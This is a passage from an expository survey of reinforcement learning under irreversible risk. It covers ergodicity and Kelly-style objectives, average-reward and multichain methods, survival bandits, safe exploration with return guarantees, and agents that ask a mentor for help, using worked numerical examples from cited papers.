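They trained 40 agents for each value of p, using Q-learning with a small neural network. Agents that made a single decision per episode switched to the safe action near p = 0.53, as expected-value maximizers should. When each episode repeated the decision several times and carried the wealth forward, the switching point quickly moved towards 0.37.

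In the second task, the agent chooses what fraction of its wealth to invest. A successful investment triples the money and a failed one loses 80% of it. An agent that maximizes expected wealth invests everything once the probability of success, q, exceeds about 0.29. The Kelly stake is a fraction 1.75q − 0.5 of wealth when that is positive, which gives 37.5% at q = 0.5. Agents trained on single rounds roughly followed the all-or-nothing rule, while agents trained on repeated rounds came close to the Kelly stake. Training one agent to handle every value of q also worked reasonably well, but took longer episodes and more training.

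These results are surprising at first because investing everything still maximizes expected final wealth after 20 rounds. Verbruggen and colleagues explain that typical outcomes dominate the agent's experience over repeated rounds. The method therefore relies on the agent not learning accurately from the rare runs that make expected wealth so high.

*An ergodicity perspective on reinforcement learning* (Baumann) shows that the policy PPO learns can depend on the training schedule. Trained on 10,000 episodes of 100 coin tosses, PPO learned a losing policy, and nine out of ten test runs ended below the starting wealth. With 1,000 episodes of 10,000 tosses, it learned a winning one. An agent that stakes everything has about a 14% chance of being ahead after 100 tosses but less than a 1 in 10³⁰ chance after 10,000, so an agent trained on the longer episodes almost never sees that strategy succeed.

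Baumann also warns that training on more of the short episodes makes the policy worse, because the agent then sees more of the extreme successes. This is a drawback in a safety method, since more data would move the agent back towards the policy it was supposed to avoid. No one can say in advance how long the episodes should be for an unfamiliar task.

### The economists' objection

Some economists object that maximizing growth matches maximizing expected utility only when utility is logarithmic. Toda (2023), in *‘Ergodicity Economics’ is Pseudoscience*, compares the two approaches for an investor choosing between a safe asset and a share fund. If the fund's expected return exceeds the safe rate by m and its volatility is σ, maximizing growth puts a fraction m/σ² of wealth into the fund. Under a common family of utility functions with risk aversion A, the fraction is m/(Aσ²). The two fractions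 are equal when A = 1, which is logarithmic utility. With m = 4% and σ = 20%, a growth maximizer puts everything into the fund, while an investor with A = 4 puts in a quarter. Ford and Kay (2023), in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, regard the approach as traditional growth optimization with a new justification. They go further than Toda and argue that growth-optimal approaches are always incompatible with expected utility theory, and that no general theory of such decisions can leave out psychology. Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues (2023), in *Reply to “The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty”*, answer that Ford and Kay mistakenly take the theory to apply only where no measurable uncertainty remains. They add that its predictions differ from those of expected utility and that laboratory experiments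 have supported them. Defenders of the theory derive the transformation from the dynamics of wealth, so they hold that the same person should be cautious when wealth compounds and risk-neutral when it adds up. The economists are right that the logarithm is one attitude to risk among many, and a designer who wants more caution than it provides can't get it from the growth rate alone.

### When ruin doesn't erase past rewards

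A logarithmic objective deters a gambler from risking ruin because going broke wipes out all earlier winnings, and the logarithm of zero is negative infinity. When a machine is destroyed, however, its return usually still includes the rewards it earned earlier. In the two-action task, an agent ruined on step 50 has a return of 150, and the logarithm of 150 is about 5, so the objective does not penalize ruin the way it does for the gambler.

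In the 100-step version, always-safe has the same expected log return as a sure return of 100, and always-risky has the same as a sure return of about 139. An agent that maximizes expected log return therefore prefers always-risky, even though that policy has a 63% chance of ruin. Over 1,000 steps, the equivalent sure returns are 1,000 for always-safe and about 173 for always-risky, so the agent prefers always-safe. As with expected return, maximizing expected log return favors the safe policy here only when the agent has enough future reward to lose.

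The long-run average reward is much stricter. Always-safe averages 1 point a step, while always-risky averages 0, whatever the size of the hazard or the extra reward. If the risky action gave a million points and caused ruin once in a billion steps, its expected total would be 10¹⁵ points, but its average over an endless run would still be zero. No finite failure penalty or risk-aversion setting in the earlier sections guarantees that always-safe ranks higher for every hazard.

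The drawback is that the agent gives no weight to anything temporary. It refuses a one-in-a-billion risk of ruin in exchange for a one-time reward of a trillion points, because the risk slightly lowers the expected long-run average reward, which the one-time reward doesn't affect. It is also indifferent between starting work now and starting in a million steps.

An agent that maximizes this objective avoids a hazard that recurs forever, but it can still accept a single risk of ruin for a lasting improvement. Suppose a machine can move once to a site where it earns 2 points a step forever, with a 1% chance that the move destroys it. The expected long-run average is 0.99 × 2 = 1.98, so the machine moves if staying would earn less. The time average is 2 in most runs and 0 in the rest, and averaging over runs hides the ones that failed.

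A more serious problem arises when the agent can't avoid every hazard. If even the safe action destroys the agent once in a million steps, ruin is certain under every policy, and every policy has a long-run average of 0. An agent that survives for a million steps on average therefore ranks no higher than one that survives for a hundred. Real machines wear out, so this is probably the usual case.

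Average-reward theory has a tie-breaker for such cases. Yu and Heidt (2026), in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, distinguish policies with the best long-run average, or gain, from those that also have the best bias, which accounts for the rewards along the way. When every policy ends in a state with zero reward, comparing biases means comparing expected total rewards. If the safe action has a hazard of one in a million, its expected total is a million points and the risky action's is 300, so the agent chooses the safe one. If the safe action's hazard is above 1 in 300, the agent chooses the risky one. With this tie-breaker, the agent is therefore maximizing expected return again, and will accept a higher risk of ruin for more reward. An agent that maximizes the survival rate, as Lin and colleagues' emergency controller does, would still choose the action with the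 lower hazard.

### Learning to maximize the average reward

Average-reward learning is an established branch of reinforcement learning that aims for the policy with the highest

lim E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_{T−1}]/T as T → ∞

The average-reward objective takes the expected value before taking the limit of infinite time. In the coin toss, expected wealth grows by 5% a round if the agent stakes everything, so this policy maximizes the objective even though it leaves almost every agent with nothing. Baumann and colleagues point out in their tutorial that average-reward learning therefore doesn't solve the problem of non-ergodic rewards in general.

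In the two-action task, the order of averaging makes no difference. The expected total reward of always-risky never exceeds 300, and 300/T approaches zero as T grows, as does the average in each separate run. The results agree because rewards in this task have a fixed upper limit, so a few lucky runs can't dominate the average as they do when stakes compound.

Yu and Heidt explain why irreversible mistakes are difficult for this kind of learning. In many standard problems, an agent can always recover from a bad decision, so the best long-run average is the same from every state. When some moves are irreversible, the best average depends on the agent's current state. They call such problems multichain, and give the example of a robot that goes down a slope too steep to climb back up.

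Two equations then have to hold together. The first concerns only the best long-run average g\* from each state:

g\*(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) g\*(s′)

Only actions that achieve this maximum go on to the second equation, which takes the rewards into account:

g\*(s) + h(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) h(s′) ]

Here h(s) measures the temporary advantage of starting in state s. In the two-action task, g\* is 1 in the working state and 0 in the ruined state. The safe action preserves an average of 1, while the risky action gives 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99. The first equation therefore eliminates the risky action before its reward of 3 enters the calculation, so no bonus, however large, can change the decision.

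Yu and Heidt's algorithm uses the same separation. It divides the states into regions where the agent can move around indefinitely, learns the best average reward within each region, and then learns whether to stay in a region or leave it. Yu and Heidt prove that the algorithm eventually finds a policy with the best long-run average, and describe it as the first essentially model-free method for multichain problems that doesn't rely on discounting.

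The algorithm has to know in advance which states each action can lead to, though not how likely they are. It also needs experience from all the relevant parts of the problem, which may require a simulator or several runs. An agent that has reached ruin learns nothing more about the working state. If its data include no ruin, staying safe and taking the risk both appear to have a long-run average of 1.

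Many other methods approximate the average reward with a discount factor close to 1. In the two-action task, the effective horizon needed for safe play rises from 201 steps to 2,001 if the hazard falls from 0.01 to 0.001. A designer who doesn't know the hazard can't tell how close to 1 the discount factor must be.

Policy-gradient methods face a different difficulty, because the average reward can jump when the policy changes slightly. An agent that never gambles averages 1 point a step. If it gambles once in a million steps, its chance of ruin is one in 100 million per step, and its long-run average is 0. Lee and Ryu (2026), in *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs*, prove that such jumps can't occur among policies that give every action some positive probability. Most neural-network agents search among these policies, because the usual output layer never gives an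 action a probability of exactly zero.

In the two-action task, however, every policy that keeps both actions possible has an average of 0. The gradient in Lee and Ryu's formula is therefore zero, so the agent gets no signal to gamble less. Their algorithm is guaranteed to reach nearly the best average among such policies, but here that best average is 0 and all of them achieve it. The policy that averages 1 never takes the risky action.

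## Can an agent explore safely when some mistakes cannot be undone?

The objectives compared so far rank policies once the agent knows the hazard, or at least has a probability for it. No objective can provide that probability, and an agent that tries to estimate it by taking the risk may fail irreversibly before it has an estimate.

Suppose an engineer wants to show with 95% confidence that an agent's hazard, its chance of ruin each time it takes a risk, is at most 0.001. The agent has to take the risk n times without ruin, where 0.999^n is at most 0.05, so n is about 3,000. An agent whose true hazard is 0.001 survives this test only 5% of the time. To have a 95% chance of surviving, an agent needs a true hazard of about 1 in 58,000, so the test is safe only for agents whose hazard is far below the limit it can establish.

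An agent could instead start with a guess about the hazard and update it. In the endless two-action task with γ = 0.999, an agent that knows the hazard is 0.01 plays safe, because always-safe is worth 1,000 and always-risky only 273. But if the risky action were harmless, always taking it would be worth 3,000, so an agent that gives this possibility more than about a 27% chance expects to gain by taking the risky action. Each time it survives, it becomes more confident that the action is harmless. If it starts at 50%, it is 73% sure after surviving 100 risky actions, even if the hazard really is 0.01. Only ruin would show the agent that it was wrong, and it can't use that information after ruin.

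A more risk-averse agent would demand a higher probability before its first gamble, but that probability would still have to come from somewhere.

### Traps and regret

A trap is a state or action that is not known in advance to be harmful but makes good performance unreachable from then on. Theorists usually judge a learning agent by its regret, which is how far its return falls short of the return of the best policy in hindsight. They want regret to be sublinear, or to grow more slowly than the number of steps, so that the average shortfall per step approaches zero.

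*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses two environments to show that no algorithm can guarantee safe exploration when traps are possible. In the first, action a gives a reward of 1 per step, while action b leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In the second, the two actions are swapped. The agent has no observations before its first step, so it chooses b with the same probability q in both environments. Over T steps, its expected regret is at least about qT in the first environment and (1−q)T in the second. One of these is at least T/2, and later learning cannot reduce it because the agent cannot leave the zero-reward state.

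Telling the agent that one action is safe would prevent ruin but not regret. In the two-action task, an agent that never tries the risky action loses 2 points per step forever if that action is in fact harmless.

Theorists can avoid the problem by ruling out traps, resetting the agent, or defining regret to compare the agent only with the best it could do from its present state, so past mistakes don't count. Kosoy points out that algorithms with sublinear regret under this last definition eventually enter every trap they encounter, if they work in a wide enough range of environments. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls the basic dilemma the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An untried action may lead to high or low reward forever, so the agent can neither ignore it nor risk it.

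### Why an agent that must learn everything is ruined

Sublinear regret may be too much to ask, since it holds an early mistake against the agent forever. Asymptotic optimality is a weaker standard, which requires only that the agent eventually does as well as possible from wherever it then is:

V\*(h) − V^π(h) → 0 with probability 1

Here h is everything that has happened so far, and the condition must hold in every environment that a computer could simulate. An agent in a trap meets this condition easily, because no policy would do better from there.

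Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that even this standard is dangerous. If an agent meets it, then with probability 1 every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning the agent no longer gets recognizable opportunities to cause the event with at least some fixed probability. Since the agent's own destruction is one such event, the agent either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent that can no longer do anything dangerous has probably lost many other abilities.

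The theorem assumes that the real environment contains no "heaven", where the agent could collect almost the maximum reward forever. Suppose the agent tries some behaviour only n times, although it keeps getting the opportunity. A second environment could be identical to the real one until the agent tries the behaviour once more, and then give the maximum reward forever. The agent never makes that extra attempt, so it sees and does the same things in both environments. In the second one it keeps passing up the maximum reward, so it is not asymptotically optimal there. An agent that is asymptotically optimal in every environment must therefore try every behaviour infinitely often. If one of these behaviours destroys the agent with probability at least ε each time, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1−ε)^n, which approaches zero as n grows.

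In the two-action task, such an agent must keep gambling even after it has good evidence about the hazard. It can leave longer and longer gaps between gambles, but each gamble still carries a hazard of 0.01, so ruin is certain. Cohen and colleagues prove a similar result for agents that become optimal only on average over time, provided the opportunity for destruction keeps arising on a fixed share of steps.

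The theorem gives no timescale, and a machine might wear out long before exploration destroys it. The result also assumes that the agent must succeed in every computable environment, including strange ones where an action yields an enormous reward only on the 1,001st attempt. A Bayesian agent that maximizes expected return under its own beliefs doesn't have to meet this requirement, and may stop exploring.

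Cohen and colleagues give an example with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, but the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the date never comes and a 25% chance that it has already come. With returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, trying the second action once and giving up if it fails has an expected return of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. After a failed attempt at step 100, the agent thinks there is less than a 1% chance that the action will ever give a reward. Another attempt then has an expected return of at most 0.46, so the agent is better off not trying again. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable, even though the agent may miss a large reward.

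But a Bayesian agent is only as safe as its initial beliefs. The agent that gambled because it estimated a 27% chance of harmlessness was also maximizing expected return.

### When losses give some warning

In the two-action task, the agent cannot recover from even one bad outcome. With other dangers, ruin takes a series of losses, so the agent gets some warning. Riou, Honda and Sugiyama (2022) study this second case in *The Survival Bandit Problem*, using a version of the multi-armed bandit, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among K actions, or arms, with unknown reward distributions. The agent starts with a budget B. Each reward is −1, 0 or 1 and is added to the budget, and the run ends if the budget reaches zero. The problem might describe an investor with limited capital, or a clinical trial that an ethics committee will stop if too many patients do badly.

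If the agent uses only one arm, its chance of eventual ruin is

[P(−1)/P(+1)]^B

or 1 if that is smaller. The main simulation has three arms and a budget of 9:

| Arm | P(−1) | P(0) | P(+1) | Average reward | Chance of ruin using only this arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 13% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.2% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.20 | 100% |

An agent that knew these numbers would use the second arm while its budget was small, then switch to the first, which earns more.

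An agent that doesn't know them can fall short in two ways. In a long run of T steps, its expected total reward is roughly

P(survival) × (expected total reward if ruin were impossible)

because a ruined run ends at about −B, which is tiny compared with what a survivor earns. The second factor involves ordinary regret, which good bandit algorithms keep sublinear. But every percentage point added to the probability of ruin costs 1% of everything a survivor would have earned, and that loss grows in proportion to T.

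No policy can always avoid this loss. The agent knows nothing on its first step, so at least one of the K arms has at most a 1/K chance of being picked, and that arm may be the best one. Suppose the budget is 3 and two arms pay +1 with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5, and −1 otherwise. An agent that always uses the better arm survives 70.4% of the time. If it picks its first arm at random and then always uses the better one, it survives 69.1% of the time. That one uninformed step lowers its expected total by about 1.8%, no matter how long the run is.

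No policy is best for every set of arms, so Riou and colleagues look for one that is Pareto-optimal. Any policy that earns more than a Pareto-optimal one with some set of arms must earn less with another, counting only differences that grow in proportion to T.

They start with a family of policies called EXPLOIT, which divide the budget among the arms and stop using an arm when its losses have used up its share. Ruin then requires every arm to exhaust its share. With shares of 3 each, the chance of this in the main simulation is

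0.8³ × 0.5³ × 1 ≈ 6.4%

compared with 0.2% for an agent that knows which arm is safest. Riou and colleagues prove that no policy can improve on the EXPLOIT probability of ruin for some arms without doing worse for others. This is a low bar, because it holds for any division of the budget. A split of 7, 1 and 1 has a 0.6% chance of ruin if the large share happens to go to the second arm, and a 40% chance if it goes to the third.

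Within these limits, the agent can choose arms by a standard method such as UCB (upper confidence bound), which adds a bonus to the estimated reward of arms the agent has seldom tried. The resulting policy, EXPLOIT-UCB, may stop choosing the best arm after a few early losses. The final algorithm therefore gives every arm a new, larger share once the budget has grown well beyond B². If the designer knows T in advance and sets one parameter accordingly, this algorithm is Pareto-optimal in expected reward, with almost no increase in the risk of ruin. The proof covers only rewards of −1, 0 and 1.

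To compare algorithms in simulation, Riou and colleagues use survival regret, the shortfall against a benchmark with the same chance of ruin as an equal split of the budget:

(1 − P(ruin under an equal split)) × (best average reward) × T − (expected total reward)

The benchmark already allows for some ruin caused by ignorance, so an algorithm can keep this regret sublinear even though it can't match an informed agent. The next table shows how often each algorithm was ruined within 20,000 steps, based on 200 runs per figure, or 500 in the last row. Thompson sampling is a standard method that picks each arm with the probability that it is the best.

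| Budget | Average rewards of the arms | UCB | Thompson sampling | EXPLOIT-UCB | Final algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.10, 0.05, −0.20 | 10% | 30% | 5.5% | 4.5% |
| 9 | 0.08, 0.04, −0.10 | 15% | 31% | 9% | 8% |
| 9 | 0.04, 0.01, −0.10 | 57% | 75% | 40% | 52% |
| 30 | 0.08, 0.04, −0.10 | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| 30 | 0.01, 0.002, −0.10 | 68% | 76% | 50% | 56% |

Thompson sampling is among the best methods for ordinary bandits, but it was ruined most often in every setting. It had the lowest survival regret when a budget of 30 made ruin rare. When the arms were barely profitable, at least half of the runs ended in ruin even with that budget.

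In the first two rows, the small difference between the last two columns could be chance. The 52% in the third row is harder to explain, because the paper's bound puts the final algorithm's risk there at about 40%. EXPLOIT-UCB was ruined less often in that setting but had a much larger survival regret, because it often stopped pulling the best arm.

Veroutis and Godin (2024), in *Survival Multiarmed Bandits with Bootstrapping Methods*, let the designer set a failure penalty, λ. Their agent maximizes its expected gain in budget minus λ times its probability of ruin. To evaluate an arm, it simulates 100 possible futures, using rewards drawn at random from those the arm has already produced, and averages the results. It then adds a UCB bonus so that it doesn't neglect unfamiliar arms.

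The experiment used eight arms whose average rewards were close to zero, a starting budget of 0.5 and 500 steps. The results are averages over 1,000 runs.

| Policy | Runs that survived | Average final budget |
|---|---|---|
| UCB | 19.5% | 0.81 |
| λ = 0 | 34.6% | 1.49 |
| λ = 1 | 42.7% | 1.62 |
| λ = 10 | 69.7% | 1.72 |
| λ = 100 | 73.6% | 1.84 |
| λ = 1,000 | 74.6% | 1.74 |

Even with λ = 0 the agent did better than UCB, because its simulations include the rewards it would lose after ruin. Up to λ = 100, more caution improved both survival and the final budget. Beyond that, survival improved slightly but the final budget shrank. A second version explores less when its budget is low, which raised survival from 43% to 62% at λ = 1 but made little difference at high λ.

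This method works only for dangers that show up in past rewards. In the two-action task, an agent that resamples its own history has seen only rewards of 3 from the risky action, so none of its simulated futures include ruin, and λ has no effect.

### Exploring only where there is a way back

An agent can avoid many traps by never going anywhere it might not be able to leave. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, compare this to a beginner learning to fly a model helicopter by hovering low enough to land safely at any moment. They call a policy δ-safe if an agent following it, when recalled at a random time, will get home with probability at least δ.

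The probability comes from the agent's beliefs about how its environment works, so the designer has to supply reasonable initial beliefs. These beliefs usually have to link different places, so the agent can learn about a place before going there. A Mars rover, for instance, can see the height of the ground ahead.

An agent may fail to get home even when a return route exists. Suppose it knows that one of two routes leads home but not which one, and it can't turn back from the wrong one. It has only a 50% chance of choosing correctly. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore require a single return plan that works with probability δ across all the possibilities the agent considers. Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so their algorithm uses a stricter condition that is easier to check. It first finds the best return plan, subtracting a penalty wherever the agent is unsure what its actions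 will do. It then looks for the most informative exploration that keeps the estimated chance of return above δ.

They simulated a rover on a real map of Mars, covering 2 km by 1 km, for 15,000 steps. The rover could go down steep slopes but climb only gentle ones. Without a safety requirement, it soon got stuck in a crater. It learned 2.4 times as much about the terrain with δ = 0.98 and 11 times as much with δ = 0.70, measured by the reduction in the entropy of its map. At δ = 1 it couldn't explore at all.

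The algorithm makes a new plan after every step and treats the rover's current position as home. The 98% therefore applies to each plan, not to the whole expedition, and the risks can add up, as they can with a constraint that the agent renews at every step.

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) offers a guarantee for the whole exploration, but under stronger assumptions. The agent knows where each action leads, and actions have no random effects. It doesn't know each state's safety value r(s), which must stay above a threshold h. It starts in a small set of states that the designer knows to be safe, and it can take noisy measurements of r wherever it goes. The value of r changes by at most L per unit of distance.

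If the agent is confident that r is at least l(s′) in a state s′ it already considers safe, then another state s at distance d is also safe when

l(s′) − Ld ≥ h

For example, if the safety value is 5 units above the threshold and can change by at most 1 unit per metre, every state within 5 metres is safe. The agent enters such a state only if it can get there and back through other safe states. Among the states it may visit whose measurement could enlarge the safe set, it goes to the one it is most uncertain about. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with a probability the designer chooses, this algorithm never enters an unsafe state and finds everything it can safely reach, to within a chosen accuracy, after a finite number of measurements.

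The test area was a 120 by 70 metre patch of Mars, with a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30°, but the algorithm limited it to 25° as a precaution. The algorithm explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 iterations without an unsafe action. A version that didn't check for a return path soon got stuck. A version without the slope limit eventually attempted an unsafe climb, and so did random exploration. A version that always went to the most uncertain safe place, whether or not this could enlarge the safe set, avoided danger but covered only a small part of the area.

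For this test, Turchetta and colleagues replaced the cautious confidence limits in their theorem with narrower ones, which are meant to keep each iteration safe but do not guarantee safety for the whole run. They also had to tune the terrain model.

Neither method would help much in the two-action task, where the danger comes from the action itself. An agent that survives the risky action is already safe, and it learns nothing about the hazard from taking the safe action. Some useful actions, such as a surgeon's incision or a rocket launch, also cannot be undone even when they go well.

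### Asking a mentor

An agent can learn about a danger without facing it if someone else already knows about it. Kosoy argues that this assumption is often realistic, because people have the knowledge needed for any task they can do themselves, even if they can't write it down. In delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can hand any decision to an advisor, who acts in its place while the agent watches.

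The advisor must never take an action that reduces the best achievable long-run reward, and in every state it must take a long-run optimal action with probability greater than some ε. The second condition is weak, so a safe advisor can still perform badly, and an agent that copied it forever could have large regret.

Suppose the agent in the two-action task delegates to the advisor to learn whether the risky action is harmless or has a hazard of 0.01. If the action is dangerous, the advisor never takes it. If it is harmless, it is also the best action, so the advisor takes it with probability greater than ε. With ε = 0.1, the advisor would avoid a harmless action 30 times in a row less than about 4% of the time. If the advisor avoids the action in thirty delegations, the agent therefore has good evidence that it is dangerous. If the advisor takes it once, the agent knows that it is harmless.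 If the agent tried the risky action itself, it would need hundreds of trials to distinguish the two cases reliably, and would probably be ruined first if the action were dangerous.

Kosoy's algorithm starts with a finite list of N hypotheses about the environment and the advisor. At regular intervals, it picks one at random, weighted by current probability, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take the same action under every hypothesis still on the list. If not, it delegates the action to the advisor. It also drops hypotheses that have become very unlikely, which reduces the need to delegate but leaves a small chance of dropping the true one.

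With an effective horizon of H = 1/(1−γ), the regret grows no faster than H^(3/4) and the number of delegations no faster than H^(1/4). Both are sublinear, so over a long enough horizon the agent does almost as well as possible and rarely needs help. But the regret bound also contains a factor of N^(3/2). If the remaining factors are close to 1, the bound for N = 10 hypotheses is uninformative until the effective horizon reaches about a million steps. The algorithm may do much better in practice, but Kosoy reports no experiments.

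Cohen and colleagues propose a different agent, called Mentee, which considers every computable environment. It is more likely to defer to its mentor when it expects to learn more from doing so. Its initial uncertainty is finite, so it has only a limited amount to learn, and its probability of deferring approaches zero. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor. No computer could run the full agent, but a simplified version outperformed its mentor and several asymptotically optimal agents in a small environment with traps.

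In their 2024 paper on avoiding catastrophe, Plaut and colleagues do without a list of hypotheses and rely on similarity between situations. If the mentor has shown the agent what to do in situation x′, then doing the same in situation x lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most

L × (distance between x and x′)

where L is a constant that the agent doesn't have to know. The agent can therefore act alone in familiar situations and ask for help when nothing it has asked about before is close enough.

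This assumption isn't enough on its own. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor for help on a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. A rough calculation suggests why. To keep the total added risk small over T steps, the agent can copy only advice from within a distance of about 1/T. Covering an n-dimensional space that finely takes about T^n questions, which is at least one per step.

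The agent can succeed if the mentor's behaviour also follows a rule from a known class that is simple enough to learn by standard methods. As the number of steps T grows, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run then approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks for help approaches zero. This guarantee is much stronger than sublinear regret. A 1/√T chance of catastrophe per step also approaches zero as T grows, but over 10,000 steps it leaves practically no chance of survival.

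Avoiding catastrophe isn't the only goal of most agents, so in 2025 Plaut and colleagues extended the result to ordinary rewards in environments with traps and infinitely many states. Their algorithm follows a standard learning method by default but asks for help in unfamiliar states. They prove that any algorithm with a general guarantee against catastrophe in the earlier model also earns nearly as much as the mentor in this one. The regret grows roughly as

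T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

where n is again the number of dimensions, and the number of questions is sublinear too. The regret bound is weak when n is large. To guarantee a tenfold reduction in average regret, the run has to be 10,000 times as long with one dimension and 10²² times as long with ten.

The agent is also compared only with its mentor. If a human mentor has a hazard of 0.001 per step, an agent that matches the mentor has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. Kosoy's agent can outperform its advisor, but only because the theory assumes that the advisor never enters a trap.

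A mentor could instead watch the agent and veto dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues think this is better if the mentor can recognize every danger, since it interrupts the agent less. But a person may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and may then miss the danger when the agent tries it.
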